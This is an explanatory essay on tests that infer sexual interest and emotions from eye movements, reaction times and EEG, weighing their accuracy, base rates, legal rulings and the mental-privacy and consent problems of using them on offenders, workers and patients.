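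Existing tests for sexual interest in children have serious faults. Many forensic clinics, especially in North America, use phallometry, the measurement of penile blood flow that Czech officials tried on asylum seekers. *Eye tracking and child sexual offenders* (Godet and Niveau, 2021) gives its sensitivity as about 60% and notes that some men may be able to suppress the response. *Assessing paedophilic sexual preferences in child sexual offenders using eye-tracking methods* (Mens, Masthoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that lie detectors remain controversial and that brain scans are expensive and can be stressful. Eye tracking is cheap, requires no physical contact and works without pornography. Researchers also hope that a person's first glance is too quick to fake.

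### Interest, diagnosis, offence and risk

Paedophilic interest is sexual attraction to children who have not reached puberty. Under DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, it is a disorder only if the attraction is intense and recurs over at least six months, and the person has either acted on it or suffers distress or difficulty with other people because of it. *Are There Any Biomarkers for Pedophilia and Sexual Child Abuse?* (Jordan, Wild and colleagues, 2020) explains that a man who has never acted on the attraction and is not troubled by it has the interest but not the disorder. An offence is an act, whatever the motive, and risk is the probability of another offence.

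Many men who abuse children do not have the disorder. Jordan and colleagues report that about half of them meet the criteria, while Mens and colleagues give a range of 10% to 50%. Some of the others offend when an opportunity arises or during a personal crisis.

A survey of 4,918 men in Australia, Britain and the United States suggests that sexual interest in children and sexual behaviour with minors are loosely connected (Woodlock, Whitten and colleagues, *Differentiating Men With Sexual Interest in Children*, 2026). Of the men surveyed, 5.5% reported the interest but not the behaviour, 6.4% reported the behaviour but not the interest, and 4.6% reported both. So 58% of the men who reported the behaviour did not report the interest. These figures do not measure paedophilia or crime, because "interest" covered attraction to anyone aged 15 or under, and "behaviour" covered anyone under 18,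 including sexual conversations online and some legal relationships. Some men may also have admitted one thing and hidden the other.

The link between interest and reoffending is well established but weak. Hoffmann, Sinke and colleagues (2025), in *Viewing Time Behavior in a Diverse Sample*, cite a difference of 0.32 standard deviations between men who reoffended and men who did not. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen man who reoffended would show stronger interest than a randomly chosen man who did not about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link.

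Research designs can make it hard to separate sexual interest in children from offending. *Patterns of risk*, a brain-imaging study by Popovic, Wertz and colleagues, trained a classifier on 14 paedophilic offenders and 15 controls. All 14 offenders had both the interest and a history of offending, so any difference between their brains and those of the controls could be related to either. Recognising men who have already offended is also a different task from predicting who will offend.

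### Where the eyes go

Most of the eye-tracking studies use two tasks, with computer-generated figures so that no real child appears. In the first, an adult figure and a child figure appear side by side, and the tracker records how quickly the eyes of the man being tested land on each. The theory is that something sexually relevant attracts the eye before a person decides where to look.

The second task measures distraction. The man decides whether two drawings of stacked cubes show the same object from different angles while a picture of a person is on the same screen. The tracker records how soon he looks at the person and how long he takes to look at the cubes. *Impaired Attentional Control in Pedophiles in a Sexual Distractor Task* (Jordan, Fromberger and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 22 patients with paedophilia and 57 other men. Godet and Niveau report that the best measure had a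 sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 84.9%.

Both tasks measure attention, which has many causes besides desire. People also look at things that are new or emotionally charged. A man awaiting a decision on his release may look at a picture of a child because he is afraid of what the test will show.

The research covers very few people. Godet and Niveau found six studies, five of them from one German project that used roughly the same 22 patients each time. The sixth compared 13 offenders with 13 non-offenders and found almost no differences. Five years later, Mens and colleagues found ten publications that met their criteria, but six came from the German project. Counting those six as one study leaves five independent studies, each with 10 to 43 diagnosed or presumed paedophilic offenders.

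The pooled results depend on the comparison group. Men with paedophilia who had offended against children looked at pictures of children sooner than men who had offended against adults, by 0.88 standard deviations. This difference is large, but it comes from only two studies, one of which had just eight men in the comparison group. The difference from ordinary men in the community, whom a screening programme would mostly test, was 0.35 standard deviations and not statistically significant, possibly because the studies were too small to detect it. The total time spent looking at the pictures did not reliably separate the groups.

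All five studies had a high risk of bias in how they selected patients. In the German project, the patients averaged 42 years old and the healthy controls 25, although the researchers adjusted for age. None of the studies measured how quickly each man's eyes moved in general, so part of the difference in first glances might not reflect sexual interest.

Psychiatrists most need to know whether a man who has abused a child is attracted to children, and the studies also leave that question open. Only one study included offenders without a diagnosis of paedophilia, and it grouped them with volunteers. Mens and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether eye tracking can distinguish offenders with paedophilia from those without it.

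### A classifier that combines both tasks

In *Machine-learning classification of documented pedophilic sexual interest from eye-tracking patterns*, Popovic, Jordan and colleagues (2026) tested 124 men at five German sites, 34 of whom had a documented diagnosis of paedophilia. Their best classifier used measurements from two tasks. It correctly classified 30 of the 34 men with a diagnosis (a sensitivity of 88.2%) and 79 of the 90 without one (a specificity of 87.8%). A version that used only nine measurements did almost as well.

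The researchers used nested cross-validation, in which they repeatedly set some men aside, tuned the classifier on the rest, and scored it only on the men set aside. This guards against the kind of data leakage that probably inflated the score in the dating-app study. However, the headline figures come from the best of several models, so they may be slightly too high.

Popovic and colleagues also tested the simpler version on 32 healthy men from outside the original sample, and it classified none of them as having the diagnosis. This is encouraging about false alarms, but a group of 32 is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. Because none of the men had the diagnosis, the test also could not show whether the classifier would detect new cases. A program that classified everyone as healthy would have scored just as well. The researchers call for tests on representative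 groups that include men with and without the diagnosis.

Several of the researchers, including Kirsten Jordan and Peter Fromberger, also worked on the German project that produced most of the earlier papers. An independent team would need to repeat the result before clinics could rely on it.

The classifier also learned from documented diagnoses, and clinicians can more easily document paedophilia in a man who admits to it. If one of the 90 other men had hidden his interest, flagging him would have counted as an error. Godet and Niveau raise a related concern about the earlier studies, because most of the patients were in treatment and had probably accepted their condition more than men who deny it. Yet the main reason for wanting such a test is to assess men who deny it.

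### From the clinic to the public

In the German sample, 27% of the men had a diagnosis. The classifier flagged 41 men and was right about 30 of them, or 73%. Suppose that someone used it to screen the public and that 1% of the men tested had the interest. This figure is an assumption, since estimates vary widely with the people surveyed and the method. With the same sensitivity and specificity:

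PPV = (0.882 × 0.01) / (0.882 × 0.01 + 0.122 × 0.99) ≈ 7%

Among 10,000 men, the classifier would correctly flag 88 of the 100 who had the interest and wrongly flag about 1,210 of the 9,900 who did not. The table shows how the result changes with the base rate.

| Share with the interest | Correct flags per 1,000 men | False flags | Cases missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 441 | 61 | 59 | 88% |
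| 27% (the German sample) | 242 | 89 | 32 | 73% |
| 3% | 26 | 119 | 4 | 18% |
| 1% | 9 | 121 | 1 | 7% |

The top row is closest to a clinic that assesses men convicted of abusing children. *Prevalence of pedophilia in a forensic psychiatric population in Switzerland* (Anselmetti et al., 2025) confirms that paedophilia is common in forensic populations. If a psychiatrist thought, from a man's history, that he was as likely as not to have a sexual interest in children, a flag would raise the probability to 88% and a negative result would lower it to 12%. This would be useful if the error rates hold for men who deny the interest. The psychiatrist could also compare the result with interviews, police files and the man's behaviour in treatment, and could ask more questions about a surprising result before anyone acted on it.

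Even so, Godet and Niveau reject the claim that eye tracking can diagnose paedophilia, because eye tracking addresses only one part of the definition. In their 2020 review, Jordan and colleagues judged that no biological or behavioural marker was ready for clinical use and that combining several measures was the most promising approach. The 2026 classifier partly does this by combining two tasks, but both rely on eye movements.

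Screening is much harder to defend, but the argument for it deserves a serious answer. Suppose a sports federation wanted to test every man who applied to coach children. Child sexual abuse is common and can do lasting damage. Mens and colleagues cite global figures in which about one in five women and one in seven men report having experienced it. A man who is turned away from coaching can do something else with his free time, so one might think it worth wrongly flagging many men to protect even a few children.

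But at a base rate of 1%, the federation would wrongly reject about 14 men for each one it correctly identified. If anyone learned why, those men would suffer severe damage to their work, friendships and family lives. The federation would also miss men who abuse children without being particularly attracted to them. A rule that no adult may be alone with a child would protect children from both kinds of men without requiring the federation to guess what any applicant desires.

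For half of the flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the test's false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.9%. To be reasonably confident that the rate was that low, researchers would need to test at least 335 ordinary men with no false alarms, about ten times as many as in the German check.

Another test measures viewing time without an eye tracker. The man rates how attractive he finds each picture while a computer unobtrusively times how long he takes. *Scoring Algorithms to Optimize Viewing Time Measures of Sexual Interest in Children*, an August 2026 paper, reports that such tests are widely used but that nobody had systematically studied or standardised their scoring. Two testers could therefore flag different men from the same recordings, so testers would also need to fix the scoring in advance.

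### Hiding a preference from an EEG

People can fake a viewing-time test. Hoffmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants pretended to have a different sexual preference and produced matching scores. EEG might be harder to fool, because the brain starts responding to a picture before a person can press a button.

*Automaticity of Early Sexual Attention* (Ziogas, Habermeyer and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on 40 heterosexual and 40 gay men. The researchers hoped that the method might eventually help to detect paedophilic interest, and used sexual orientation as a stand-in because men with paraphilic interests are difficult to recruit. A government could also use the method to identify gay men. The researchers told half of each group to behave throughout the session as if they had the opposite orientation.

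In the main task, a picture of a clothed or naked man or woman appeared with a black dot at one of nine positions, and the participant pressed the matching key as fast as he could. Participants responded more slowly to pictures of the gender they preferred. The men who were lying showed a smaller delay and were slower overall, so lying affected the reaction times.

In the EEG, an early brain response, 150 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, differed between pictures of naked and clothed people but did not show which gender the man preferred. A later response, at 250 to 500 milliseconds, differed between preferred and non-preferred genders. On average, this later response was about the same in liars and truthful men. Ziogas and colleagues conclude that it has more potential than reaction times for detecting a hidden preference.

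The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. A lie can hide a man's preference only if it changes the difference between his responses to men and to women, and lying did seem to change this difference in the late response (p = 0.001). The effect on reaction times was less clear (p = 0.026). The late response was also smaller for the preferred gender than for the other, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In a second task, the effect of preference on the late response was not statistically significant.

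All these results are averages over groups of men. The experiment did not classify individuals, so it has no sensitivity or specificity to compare with the eye-tracking classifier's.

The study also provides little evidence about unwilling people. The men who lied were volunteers following instructions. They sat still while someone spent about 45 minutes fitting electrodes to their heads, kept their eyes on the centre of the screen and tried to do the task well. They had nothing to lose if their lies failed, and some may have stopped lying between reminders. The researchers did not tell them what pattern the test was looking for, whereas a suspect might learn it from a lawyer or the internet.

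A suspect could also refuse to cooperate. The researchers had to discard one man's data from the first task and two men's from the second because only about half of their answers were correct. Someone who pressed keys at random would probably spoil the test in the same way, although the examiner would notice. Ziogas and colleagues also point out that a person facing criminal proceedings is under much more stress than a study participant, and that signs of stress may come from lying or, in an innocent suspect, from the fear of not being believed.

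### EEG tests in Indian criminal cases

Indian investigators have used EEG for a different purpose, to find out what suspects know about a crime. In the Brain Electrical Activation Profile (BEAP) test, the examiner presents details of the crime and looks for a brain response that suggests recognition. A guilty person might recognise the murder weapon, but so might a witness or someone who had seen it on the news.

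In *Smt. Selvi & Ors. v. State of Karnataka* (2010), India's Supreme Court ruled that nobody may be forced to undergo BEAP, a lie detector test or narcoanalysis (questioning under the influence of a drug), during a criminal investigation or at any other time (JURIST, *India high court bans 'truth drugs' in criminal investigations*, 2010). The ruling protects witnesses as well as suspects.

India's Supreme Court found that compulsory tests violate the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself. It also found that they breach "substantive due process", the standard the state must meet before it restricts personal liberty (Slaw, *India's Supreme Court Rules Against Involuntary Tests*, 2010). The first objection would apply even to an accurate test. If an EEG could reliably show that a man remembered burying a body, forcing him to take it would make him a more effective witness against himself.

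The court still allowed voluntary tests, subject to safeguards, and courts may admit material that investigators later discover with the help of such a test. If a voluntary test led the police to a buried knife, for example, the prosecution could use the knife as evidence.

In August 2010, a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, asked whether the loss of these tests would further entrench "third degree" interrogation, meaning the use of violence (Rajya Sabha, 2010). The government replied by citing the constitutional ban on compelling an accused person to testify against himself, and added that the court had ordered strict adherence to guidelines from the National Human Rights Commission. Replacing beatings with tests would not solve the problem, even if most suspects would prefer an EEG cap to a beating, because police who beat suspects to get confessions could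 also beat them to get consent to a test.

If BEAP worked, it could connect a suspect with a particular crime by showing that they recognised a detail only the offender could know. In the eye-tracking tasks, a response to pictures of children would at most suggest an attraction. Many people have this attraction without committing any crime, and many offenders do not have it.

### Judging interest and judging acts

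Hoffmann and colleagues gave a viewing-time test to 320 men in Germany, an unusually good sample for separating sexual interest from behaviour. Of these men, 151 were attracted to children who were prepubescent or in early puberty. Within this group, 74 had committed a contact offence against a child and 77 had not, although most of the 77 had used abuse images or other pictures of children. The other 169 men preferred adults, and 28 of them had committed a contact offence.

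Each man's score was his longest average response time for any category of child pictures minus his longest for any category of adult pictures, in milliseconds. A positive score suggests an interest in children. Among the men attracted to children, the average was 48 for those who had committed a contact offence and 154 for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A court could not have used the score to tell which of these men had abused a child. The men without a contact offence took about 250 to 400 milliseconds longer over the pictures of children, so treating a long response as a sign of danger would have rated them as the more dangerous group.

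Among the men who preferred adults, those who had committed an offence scored −511 on average, compared with −949 for those who had not. The offenders had probably not all acted out of a hidden interest in children. Three-quarters of them had been in prison or a secure hospital, which Hoffmann and colleagues suggest might have changed how they responded to the pictures. They may also have been less interested in adults. Either way, a viewing-time score partly reflects something other than a preference for children.

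At a trial, this kind of evidence could easily mislead a jury. If a teacher were accused of touching a pupil on a particular afternoon, a positive result would not place him in the room or contradict his account, but jurors who heard it might find it very hard to consider the remaining evidence fairly. Godet and Niveau are especially concerned about diagnosing paedophilia before a trial, when the defendant is still presumed innocent. They also see little use for eye tracking in cases that involve only abuse images, because the images may already be enough evidence of sexual interest in children.

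Police could make a similar mistake before there was even a suspect. After a child disappeared, detectives might want to question every local man whom a screening programme had once flagged. At the 1% base rate, about 93% of the men on that list would not have the interest, and most of the remainder would have had nothing to do with the case. The list would also draw attention away from men with a known history of violence or a connection to the child. (EU law restricts predictions of crime that rest solely on profiling.)

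Decisions about treatment and release come after conviction, when the court has to consider what the man might do next. His sexual interest in children is relevant to these decisions, and ignoring it would put children at risk. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a study in which viewing time helped predict sexual reoffending among men with a history of offences against children. Eye tracking might also help therapists check whether treatment has improved a man's control over his attention, but researchers have yet to show that such a change makes him less likely to offend.

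The stakes are highest in civil commitment, which keeps a person in custody after their sentence ends because a court considers another offence likely. *Sexual Interest and Arousal in Males Who Are Civilly Committed*, published in September 2026, describes research on these men using a commercial viewing-time test called Affinity 2.5. The test shows 80 pictures of clothed people of various ages and ranks each man's response times relative to one another, so even a man with little sexual interest in anyone will have a top-ranked category. The ranking does not show how strong his interest is, how well he controls it, or whether he would have access to children if the court released him.

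## Consent, and the harm an accurate inference can do

Most of the harm described so far came from tests that did not work, or from officials and partners who trusted a test too much. Better tests would prevent some of it, but they would not answer a separate complaint: that people's feelings and desires are their own to disclose, and that someone who infers them correctly may still wrong them. Mental privacy is a person's control over whether others learn what the person thinks, feels or wants. The argument that unannounced inference violates it has three premises and a conclusion:

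1. People are entitled to decide whether to disclose a feeling.
2. Bodily signals are largely involuntary, so people cannot hold them back as they can hold back a remark.
3. Someone who agrees to a measurement has not agreed to every inference that others could draw from it.
4. So anyone who draws such an inference without telling the person takes the decision away from them.

### Reading faces and reading sensors

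The first premise seems too broad. People often blush, sigh and frown in front of each other, and a friend who notices a blush has done nothing wrong. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg made this kind of objection to critics of surveillance cameras, and later to critics of brain-reading technology. He argued that anyone who accepts a neighbour watching the street from a window but objects to a camera must find a relevant difference in how the two operate, and he thinks there is none. In *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy from Leiden University, Prégent (2026) expects that Ryberg would say the same about emotion recognition.

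Other philosophers had already answered Ryberg by arguing that it matters who is watching. Annabelle Lever argued that the state has coercive power and must justify its cameras democratically, while a neighbour does not. Benjamin Goold added that institutions can monitor people and keep records in a way that a neighbour cannot. Ryberg replied that neither point shows that such monitoring violates anyone's privacy. He may be right about the word "privacy", but when an employer holds a year of a worker's stress readings, its power over her and the records it keeps make those readings dangerous.

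Prégent instead looks for a difference in how people and machines read emotions. A woman who thinks her friend looks upset is making a guess in a situation they share, and she can revise it if the friend explains, makes a joke or changes the subject. A machine classifies the friend's state regardless of what the friend is trying to show. Ryberg might call this just an improvement on human perception, but Prégent answers that small improvements can add up to something new. Each mobile phone was a slightly better telephone than the last, yet few people would now describe a smartphone as mainly a device for making calls.

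This reply is plausible, but it relies heavily on an assumption. Prégent is discussing "fully functional" systems, which are perfectly accurate, work in real time and work on everyone. She assumes that such systems are, by definition, a different practice from human recognition. That leaves open whether today's wristbands are too, and a device that does little better than chance may have more in common with a colleague who tries to guess what others feel.

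The premise should also be read narrowly, since nobody can have a right to be unreadable. Prégent defines the right to emotional privacy so that it is violated if and only if a person loses the ability to manage how readable their feelings are to others. An ordinary blush or a lucky guess is therefore not a violation. The right always carries weight, but other interests can outweigh it.

### Who has to cooperate

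Hindennach, Elfares and colleagues (2025) point out in *REFLECTing SPERET* that people have limited voluntary control over their eye movements. A man can look away from a colleague he likes, or breathe slowly before a meeting, but he would find it very hard to keep this up all day while doing his job. He has even less control over his pupils or the sweat on his palms. He can disturb the signals but rarely choose what they show, which is enough for the second premise.

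EEG needs a cooperative wearer, which protects people from being recorded secretly that way, but a camera can capture gaze, pupil size and pulse without the person's cooperation. Because camera readings are less reliable at a distance, a desk webcam controlled by a worker's employer is a more realistic worry than a police camera across the street.

Willingly wearing a headset also does not imply consent to everything others could learn from it. Someone might put one on to play a game or join a sleep study, and the recording could contain information that neither purpose requires.

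### One recording, several inferences

For *EEGEyeNet*, Kastrati, Płomecka and colleagues (2021) recorded EEG from 356 adults with 128 scalp electrodes while an infrared camera tracked their eyes. They then trained neural networks to infer from the EEG alone where people were looking, and tested the networks on people who were not in the training data.

In the simplest task, a dot appeared to the left or right and participants looked at it. Using one second of EEG, the best network identified the direction in 98.8% of cases, compared with 52.3% for always guessing the more common side. When the researchers used software to remove traces of eye movement and other interference, the best score was still 86.6%. So the usual way of cleaning a recording does not reliably remove this information. (The networks may have partly detected the brain's response to the dot, since it was always on the side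 where participants looked.)

Estimating exact position was much harder. The best network was typically off by about 70 millimetres, compared with 123 for always guessing an average position, and after the thorough cleaning no network did much better than that guess. An error of 70 millimetres might be small enough to tell which of two large pictures someone was looking at, but not to pick out one small face on a crowded page.

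Kastrati and colleagues warn that people might agree to let researchers analyse their EEG but not their gaze, and that a model like this could track it anyway. Gaze data can be very sensitive. The German tests for sexual interest in children, for example, relied on which figure a man looked at first. A volunteer who would refuse such a test might supply a crude version of the same data by joining an EEG experiment that happened to show pictures side by side.

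The third premise is sound if it leaves room for inferences that people can reasonably expect. One might object that an inference is only a thought, and nobody needs permission to think. If a colleague stops drinking wine and starts comparing prams, others may guess that she is pregnant. Similarly, a patient who agrees to an electrocardiogram can't complain that the nurse has learned his heart rate. But if he gives blood for a cholesterol test, the laboratory may not use the same sample to check him for drugs. He agreed to the purpose that the nurse explained and to whatever he could reasonably expect to follow from it.

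With these qualifications the conclusion follows, but it does not make every unannounced inference wrong. A paramedic may check an unconscious man's pulse without asking. Announcing an inference does not make it acceptable either. If an employer puts up a sign saying that the office cameras measure stress, the staff know about the inference but still have no say in it.

### What valid consent requires

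Consent is valid only if people know what others will infer about them and do with the result. They must also agree to that particular use, be free to refuse without punishment, and be able to withdraw later. In practice, each of these conditions can fail.

Researchers cannot properly inform volunteers when nobody knows at the time of recording what the data will reveal. EEG researchers have long treated eye movements as contamination to clean out, so few volunteers would have heard that a recording could reveal them. The researchers may not know either. Hindennach and colleagues quote an eye-tracking researcher who did not know whether the gaze data they had collected could identify the participants, or whether tools for doing that existed. Kastrati and colleagues warn that data like theirs could one day reveal medical conditions, yet in a standard questionnaire about the data set they answered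 "no" when asked whether it contained anything sensitive. They had not analysed its possible effects on the participants.

Hindennach and colleagues studied how eye-tracking researchers think about such risks by having 20 people, eight of them master's students, write about their own projects at two workshops. Privacy was the concern they raised most, probably in part because the workshops were about privacy and ethics. Their answers about misuse varied much more. One imagined schools using the technology to police inattentive children, and others mentioned surveillance or advertising. Some could think of no misuse, and one who did basic research dismissed the question because there was no "system" to misuse. Canada's fruit machine, which grew out of a study of shoppers' pupils, suggests that research can be misused even when it doesn't involve building a system.

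The researchers then turned these answers into a questionnaire with a seven-point scale. Another 20 eye-tracking researchers completed it and averaged 4.82, somewhat above the midpoint of 4. That suggests moderate attention to privacy and ethics, but people who agree to answer such a questionnaire may well care more about the subject than their colleagues.

Specific consent and withdrawal are difficult for a different reason. The volunteers in Kastrati and colleagues' study signed a form that allowed researchers to use their coded data indefinitely in future projects that nobody had yet defined. They could withdraw at any time and have their data permanently deleted. But the data set is online, and the laboratory cannot delete copies that others have already downloaded. Researchers have a fair defence of broad consent, because they can't describe a study that nobody has thought of, and contacting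 hundreds of people before each new one would be slow and expensive. They could still let volunteers rule out certain inferences in advance, such as those about health or sexuality. (Later re-use raises further problems.)

People cannot consent freely if refusing could harm them. An employee may fear losing her job, and a man in a secure hospital may fear that a psychiatrist will treat his refusal of an eye-tracking test as a sign of guilt. The EU court made a similar point about F, the Nigerian asylum seeker. A jealous partner can create the same pressure without any legal power.

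### People who were never asked

Even when the wearer fully consents, other people affected by the inferences may not have. In one of Prégent's invented cases, Alfred wears a watch and glasses that track his emotions to help him manage his stress. At a dinner with close friends, the system detects sexual desire whenever a friend's spouse speaks. A notification reading "arousal spike (87%)" appears on his phone, and two other guests see it.

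Prégent focuses on Alfred's loss of the chance to deal privately with a feeling he has not acted on. But the spouse loses something too. Unlike Alfred, the spouse did not choose the watch, yet is now the subject of a reading that other guests may gossip about. People whose photographs appear in attraction experiments and dating apps are in a similar position, as is anyone who talks to a person wearing a device that records its surroundings.

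Requiring permission from everyone who might cause a feeling would be absurd. Alfred could write about the dinner in his diary without asking anyone, and a private chart of his heart rate is not very different. The third party's claim is much stronger when the output identifies them and reaches someone other than the wearer. Prégent suggests that the app should have no pop-up notifications and should show Alfred his readings only when he opens it, which would prevent most of the harm in this case.

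Prégent also argues that Alfred's own consent cannot fully justify such a device. He can agree to disclose a particular feeling on a particular occasion. But if he wears a perfect emotion detector among friends, he gives up the general ability to choose what he shows, and friendship depends on that ability. She gives consent more weight where emotional expression is not central to the activity. For example, airline passengers might accept a brief emotion scan in return for faster security screening.

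The airport example depends on her assumption of perfect accuracy. With real devices, many of the frightened passengers would just be afraid of flying, and attackers are so rare that nearly every flag would be false. Her claim about Alfred also seems too restrictive. He is an adult who bought the watch, and if his friends don't mind, it is hard to see why he shouldn't be allowed to share his readings with them. The claim is more convincing when sharing harms other people. If everyone else at the table displayed their emotions, a guest who declined would look as if she had something to hide, so the others' choices would make it harder for her to refuse.

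### When the inference is right

Emotion inference can harm people whether or not it is accurate. Someone may lose a job or fall under suspicion because a system attributed to them a feeling they never had, while a correct inference exposes a feeling they may have had good reason to keep private. Developers who improve accuracy to reduce mislabeling therefore make this exposure worse.

The harms done by false and accurate inferences are not equal, and they call for different remedies. Suppose a hospital monitor had the same error rates as the invented wristband at the start, and surgeons were badly distressed at 5% of checks. In 1,000 checks it would produce 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, while a perfect monitor would produce 50 correct flags and no false ones. The perfect monitor would spare surgeons the 95 false flags, but it would expose slightly more private distress. It would also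 remove a protection, because a surgeon can dismiss a correct flag as another mistake when about two in three flags are known to be false.

Better testing and a right of appeal can reduce the number of wrong labels, but only limits on who may make the inference or see it can protect someone whose label is correct.

Prégent asks what would happen if the technology worked perfectly. Leiden University's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) describes the main example in her thesis, a surgeon called Marie. Marie is in a bitter custody dispute and is seeing a counsellor. After a difficult morning, she arrives at the hospital glad to have something else to concentrate on. She sees on a screen that she is "not emotionally ready to proceed". The system temporarily blocks her from signing orders for operations and prompts her to attend a well-being interview.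 Nurses and doctors look up in surprise, because they know her as calm.

The monitor's reading of Marie's feelings is accurate. She had kept her divorce private at work, and now she has to explain it to show that she can do her job. According to Prégent, people manage several roles, such as surgeon and mother, by choosing what to show in each. The monitor takes away that choice. Marie's colleagues may also now regard her calm as an act and trust her judgment less.

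The hospital could reasonably answer that a patient about to have an operation would want to know if the surgeon was unfit, and that surgeons who are struggling may be the last to admit it. But Prégent's assumption of perfect accuracy covers only the monitor's detection of Marie's distress, and the hospital must still infer whether she can operate safely. Surgeons may work very well while distressed, or be cheerful but impaired after two hours of sleep, so the hospital could make the wrong decision even if the monitor measured feelings without error.

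If the hospital wants to check fitness, it could test attention and steadiness of hand, which are more relevant. Prégent would also accept a private or confidential check. A warning that only Marie sees protects her best, but it leaves the decision to her, and she may misjudge her own condition. A confidential conversation with an occupational doctor seems a better compromise, because it gives the patient some protection without informing the whole department.

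Another of Prégent's examples is harder to accept. A minister publicly apologises after a teenager is killed, and viewers' phones display "remorse (10%)". The viewers discuss the score and ignore what she said about policing. Prégent argues that a public apology can serve its purpose without the matching emotion, and that doctors and police officers who deal with death every week could not cope if they had to feel each apology fully. This is persuasive for officials who speak for an institution, but less so when a politician claims a personal grief she does not feel, since voters may reasonably care about being misled. Still, a low score would not show whether the minister intended to keep her promises, which matters more to the people listening.

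### Mood monitoring at work

A real case like Marie's is most likely to involve an employer. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports that an executive at WeWork, which rents out shared offices, once suggested using cameras to track people's moods. A prototype already existed, but it gave high scores for uncomfortable smiles. Since then, Microsoft has filed a patent for recording body language and expressions in meetings, and Amazon has filed one for tracking emotions from voices. Companies never sell most of what they patent, so these filings show interest in the technology but don't establish that either company uses it.

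Nearly two-thirds of large American companies monitor their employees in some way, according to figures from the consulting firm Gartner cited in the Irish Times. That figure includes ordinary methods such as logging keystrokes, and doesn't show how many companies monitor moods. Trust for London's *Data on our minds* lists wristbands that track muscle fatigue and earbuds that measure stress, and Personnel Today's *New warning over use of AI as emotional recognition arrives* mentions heart rate and eye tracking among the measures such technology offers British companies. Brain sensors can be used to predict when someone will be productive or need a break (CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026)). California's legislature voted in August 2026 to ban employers from collecting such data with surveillance tools (Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883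 targeting AI workplace surveillance*).

Employers say closer monitoring improves safety and lets them reward good work. It might also help a nurse who is close to burnout but would never complain. In *Data subjects' perspectives on emotion artificial intelligence use in the workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues analysed written answers from 395 American adults. Respondents thought employers might use emotion AI to support their well-being, improve the working environment or reduce bias, but the risks they described outweighed these benefits. About 32% saw or expected no benefit to themselves, according to the University of Michigan School of Information.

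That percentage is not a reliable national estimate, because the researchers recruited a representative sample of 289 people and then added 106 from groups they thought more likely to be harmed, including people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people with mental illness. Many respondents were also imagining a technology they had never used, so the answers are better evidence of what people fear than of how often it happens.

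Respondents expected either to perform the emotions their employer wanted or to refuse, for example by leaving the job. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers, who had similar concerns and considered the technology a deep violation of their privacy. The researchers warn that it could enforce "emotional labour", displaying the feelings a job demands. A receptionist can fake a smile for a camera, as the WeWork prototype showed, but she can't easily fake a low heart rate. An employer using a physiological sensor could therefore penalise her for being upset even while she treats every visitor kindly.

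Drawing on workers' answers, Corvite and colleagues suggest that some of these harms would persist even if the technology became accurate and unbiased. This is consistent with Prégent's reasoning, which is based on a thought experiment.

Telling workers about monitoring would be a start, and nearly all of them want employers to be legally required to disclose AI monitoring, according to Cawley (2026) in *Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose AI*. But disclosure satisfies only the first condition of consent. Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring at Syracuse University, thinks people are moving towards accepting emotion tracking because remote work during the pandemic got them used to being watched. People can get used to monitoring without agreeing to it, particularly when the alternative is to find another job.

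Stanton also thinks that expression-tracking cameras could be useful if employers involve workers in the decision and do not use the results for "negative feedback". Workers would find it difficult to check how the results were used. A manager who has seen that someone is miserable every Monday may remember it when choosing whom to promote, even with good intentions. Reporting only team averages would help in a large department, but in a team of four everyone can guess that the score fell because a colleague had just returned from a funeral. It would be safer to show the readings only to the worker. An employer who would not want the cameras on those terms probably does not want them mainly for the worker's well-being.

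### Uses that are easier to defend

None of this rules out every use. Prégent herself says that emotion recognition could help detect neurological disorders early and help some people recognise emotions.

Some patients are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and can communicate by moving their eyes. An eye tracker that lets them choose letters on a screen uses the same signal as many of the tests above, but it gives them back the choice of what to say, which mental privacy is meant to protect. Using the software to also guess a patient's mood and report it to visitors would need separate permission.

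People with advanced dementia present a harder case, because many can neither describe their pain nor give valid consent. Prégent accepts that a reliable system could alert care home staff to growing distress. These residents' silence is not a choice, and it may leave them in pain for hours. A relative or legal representative can agree on their behalf, but only to something that serves the resident. The system should therefore report only distress, and not, for example, attraction to another resident. The harm from mistakes must also be small. A false alarm does little harm if a nurse comes to check, but much more if staff usually respond with a sedative.

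A drowsiness alarm in a car and Marie's monitor both check whether someone is fit for a dangerous task. But falling asleep directly prevents a person from driving, while a surgeon who is upset about a divorce can still operate. Drowsiness is also easier to verify than distress, and the alarm can warn the driver to pull over without alerting anyone outside the car. If a haulage company collects the alarms and uses them to question a driver about his sleepless nights with a new baby, it is using a safety device for workplace monitoring.

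Therapy is the easiest case for consent when the patient has chosen it. Someone who panics in crowds might wear a heart-rate sensor to learn which situations set off an attack, review the results with a therapist, and take the sensor off whenever she likes. The therapist should still check the readings with her. If the sensor data suggests she was frightened at her sister's wedding and she says she was dancing, she is probably right. If a court has ordered the therapy and will see the readings, she is no longer free to take the sensor off, so her agreement means much less.

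## Keeping and re-using the signals

Taking a sensor off doesn't delete the recordings already made, and these can reveal more over time as the software that analyses them improves. Someone who wore a headband in 2020 to track her sleep may have been right to think that nobody could learn much else from the data. But if the company keeps the file until 2030, it can run any classifier that exists by then on it, including any for mood, illness or attraction.

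Some companies see this as a reason to keep recordings. Beacon Biosignals, which records the brain activity of sleeping patients, has bought a business that tests people at home for sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Donoghue of Beacon told MIT News that if one of these patients develops Parkinson's disease years later, the earlier data becomes "a window into the disease before symptoms emerged". Neurologists could use such recordings to learn how to catch the disease early, but an insurer could also use them to refuse to cover the patient.

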